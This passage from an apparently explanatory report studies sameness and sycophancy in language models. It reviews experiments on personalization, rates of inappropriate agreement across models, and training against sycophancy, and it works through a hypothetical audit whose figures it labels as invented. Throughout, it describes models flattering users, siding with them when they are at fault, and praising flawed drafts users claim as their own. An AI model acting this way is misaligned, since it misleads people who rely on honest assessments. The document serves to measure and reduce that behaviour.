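One possible remedy for sameness across users is to give the model information about each user. This makes its answers depend on who is asking, but it can also reduce the variety that any one person sees.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, measured both effects. In one experiment, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person, once with no information about them and once with a summary of their ChatGPT history. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the model's choices differed from the people's.

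| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of categories | +0.29 | no significant difference |
| Variety of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose much more popular items than people did, but its choices were more varied. The personalized agent chose less popular items that were more like each other. The items became even more alike when the agent picked them one at a time, or when it knew the person's earlier film choices instead of only a general summary.

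"Distinctiveness" here means that an item is unpopular with the public. An agent that gave all 348 people the same obscure podcast would score well, so the +0.74 doesn't prove that users' choices became more different from one another.

The other experiment limits this problem, because GPT-4o could choose for each of 1,000 people only from Facebook pages that person already followed. Compared with a random selection of those pages, both agents favoured popular ones, the generic agent by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized agent by 0.08. The personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 compared with 0.21. Personalization therefore made the selections less skewed towards popular pages but also less varied for each person, though these effects are small.

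A simulation in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) also suggests that personalization can keep people's language distinct. Its simulated writers gradually adopted the language of their assistants. Without personalization, a measure of diversity among the writers fell from about 0.175 to 0.057. With full personalization, it ended at 0.171, but each writer converged on a separate style that the researchers had drawn at random, so the simulation's design largely guaranteed that diversity. Real assistants that share one underlying model might differ less.

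A company could personalize most of a list and reserve a few places for good options outside the user's profile. That should preserve some breadth, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Hiding user context leaves the default

If a model receives no information about its users, everyone who sends the same request draws from the same distribution of answers. The model can no longer mirror a user's profile, and everyone now gets its default behavior.

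A model's default answer, given without a user profile, may itself be sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. Removing the profile would therefore nearly eliminate the problem in the best model but leave the worst agreeing inappropriately almost half the time. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* used Reddit stories in which the user was clearly at fault, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user in 67.5% of them without a profile.

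The default may also be narrow, as in the earlier comparison where the version without memory recommended Tesla far more often than the real accounts did.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests a more selective approach, in which software withholds or rewrites the profile when a task calls for correcting the user. The researchers didn't test this approach, and it would miss anything the user reveals in the request, such as "I've put my savings into this."

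### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

The simplest way to try to stop sycophancy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) tested such an instruction and found that it made little difference to most models and made some more sycophantic. It reduced sycophancy most in Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but did not eliminate it.

More effective remedies can make a model reject good reasons along with bad ones. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving evidence. They then also measured how often each model corrected a wrong answer when it received a relevant passage of text. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions, in percentage points, were:

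| Training | Correct answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the user gave the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Resist pressure and accept evidence | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

A tester who measured only sycophancy would have preferred the first version. Training only to resist pressure doesn't always cause this damage. On a set of questions about people and other entities, it improved both abilities in the same model. Even training for both at once failed to improve them together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

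Current commercial models show a similar link. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models a suggestion that contradicted their answer and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is less of an advantage for Opus than it appears, because Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87).

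In open models, disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. Shapira and colleagues conclude that deferring to a user is partly a case of the general and useful process of revising an answer in light of new information. Any test of a remedy for sycophancy should therefore include users who are right and explain why.

### Asking users what they want

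Clarifying questions offer a way to vary answers without guessing from a profile. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse them with a mathematical model. A request leaves n yes-or-no preferences open, such as whether an email should begin with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each of a user's preferences differs from the group's with probability p. The chatbot asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

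U = n − k − B

so that answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are equally large and p is 0.1. If the chatbot asks no questions, it gives everyone the same output and gets half the preferences wrong, so the average benefit is 5. After one question it can guess the user's group, and each of the nine remaining guesses is wrong only 18% of the time. The average benefit rises to 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38, and the chatbot produces two different outputs. A second question lowers the benefit to 6.56, because it subtracts a point and adds little information.

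The calculation changes if 90% of users belong to one group. Serving the majority's taste without asking gives an average benefit of 8.2. Even a question that identified the group with certainty would give 10 − 1 − 0.9 = 8.1. A chatbot that maximizes the average therefore asks nothing and gives everyone the same output. That output matches only about one in ten of a minority user's preferences.

Park and colleagues then add a penalty for inequality between users. A moderate penalty can lead the chatbot to ask more questions and produce a wider range of outputs. A very large one can reduce both, because in this model the burden of questions eventually outweighs their value to the worst-off user.

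They also applied the idea to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. As the penalty for inequality grew, the best number of questions rose from 4 to 9 and then to all 10. This supports the claim about how many questions to ask, but the wider range of outputs remains a theoretical result because the test did not use a language model.

Asking the user questions helps only if the answers change the output. A chatbot that asks what a poem is for, then writes about a river regardless of the answer, makes more work for the user without adding variety. Asking about needs ("Is this for a wedding or a funeral?") also seems safer than asking about hopes ("Do you think this is your best work?"), which could invite flattery, though this is a reasonable precaution rather than a finding.

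### An audit from start to finish

Suppose users complain that a writing assistant "keeps pitching the same idea and loves everything". Its developer audits it with two requests, one for a short-story plot set in a small town and one for an opinion on a finished draft. All the audit's figures are invented.

The company first checks for phrase repetition. The assistant's pitches have an average R of 0.04, the same as pitches by human writers, so there is no excess repetition for a penalty to reduce.

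Next it collects 50 pitches for each of four groups of users: students, office workers, retirees and published novelists. In every group, 39 of the 50 pitches (78%) are about someone who finds a box of old letters. Repeated requests from a single novelist give about the same share. Among 50 pitches people wrote for the same request, the most common idea accounts for only 14%. So the diagnosis for the pitches is sameness across users. A share of 78% is high but plausible, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that one idea accounted for 71.5% of models' metaphors about change.

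For the drafts, the company varies who wrote the story and whether it has a serious plot hole. It counts an answer as praise only if the answer calls the story good overall, so that politeness doesn't affect the result.

| | Sound draft | Flawed draft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wrote this" | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| "A stranger wrote this" | 60% | 10% | 35% |

Users thought the assistant praised everything because they nearly always sent it their own work. In the company's logs, this praise would look like sameness across users. The swap shows that the praise depends on who claims to have written the story. When users say the story is theirs, the assistant praises a flawed draft almost as much as a sound one, so the diagnosis for the drafts is sycophancy.

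The company then looks for the source of each problem. Without the system prompt, 76% of pitches still involve letters, but only 30% do in a version of the model from before preference training. The habit therefore comes largely from that training, which would be slow to redo. With users' profiles and memories removed, the model still praises their own drafts 89% of the time. It is responding to the sentence "I wrote this", so hiding the profile wouldn't help.

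The company chooses a separate remedy for each fault. For pitches, the model writes 20, then software removes near-duplicates and picks one at random. For drafts, software changes "my story" to "a story" before the model judges the draft. A second step then words the verdict kindly for the writer without changing it.

Then the company repeats every test and adds a new one. In it, the writer points to a passage that resolves a supposed plot hole, and the assistant should correct its verdict.

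| | Before | First retest | Second retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Most common pitch | 78% | 18% | 18% |
| Praise for the user's sound draft | 92% | 62% | 60% |
| Praise for the user's flawed draft | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Praise for a stranger's sound draft | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Praise for a stranger's flawed draft | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Verdict corrected after a good explanation | 80% | 44% | 78% |

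Both remedies work at the first retest. The most common pitch is now about a stranger who arrives in town, and it is equally common in every group. But the assistant corrects its mistakes much less often, because the software that removes "my story" also deletes the writer's explanations. The company changes the software to remove only claims of authorship and expressions of hope. At the second retest, corrections are back to 78% and the praise hasn't returned.
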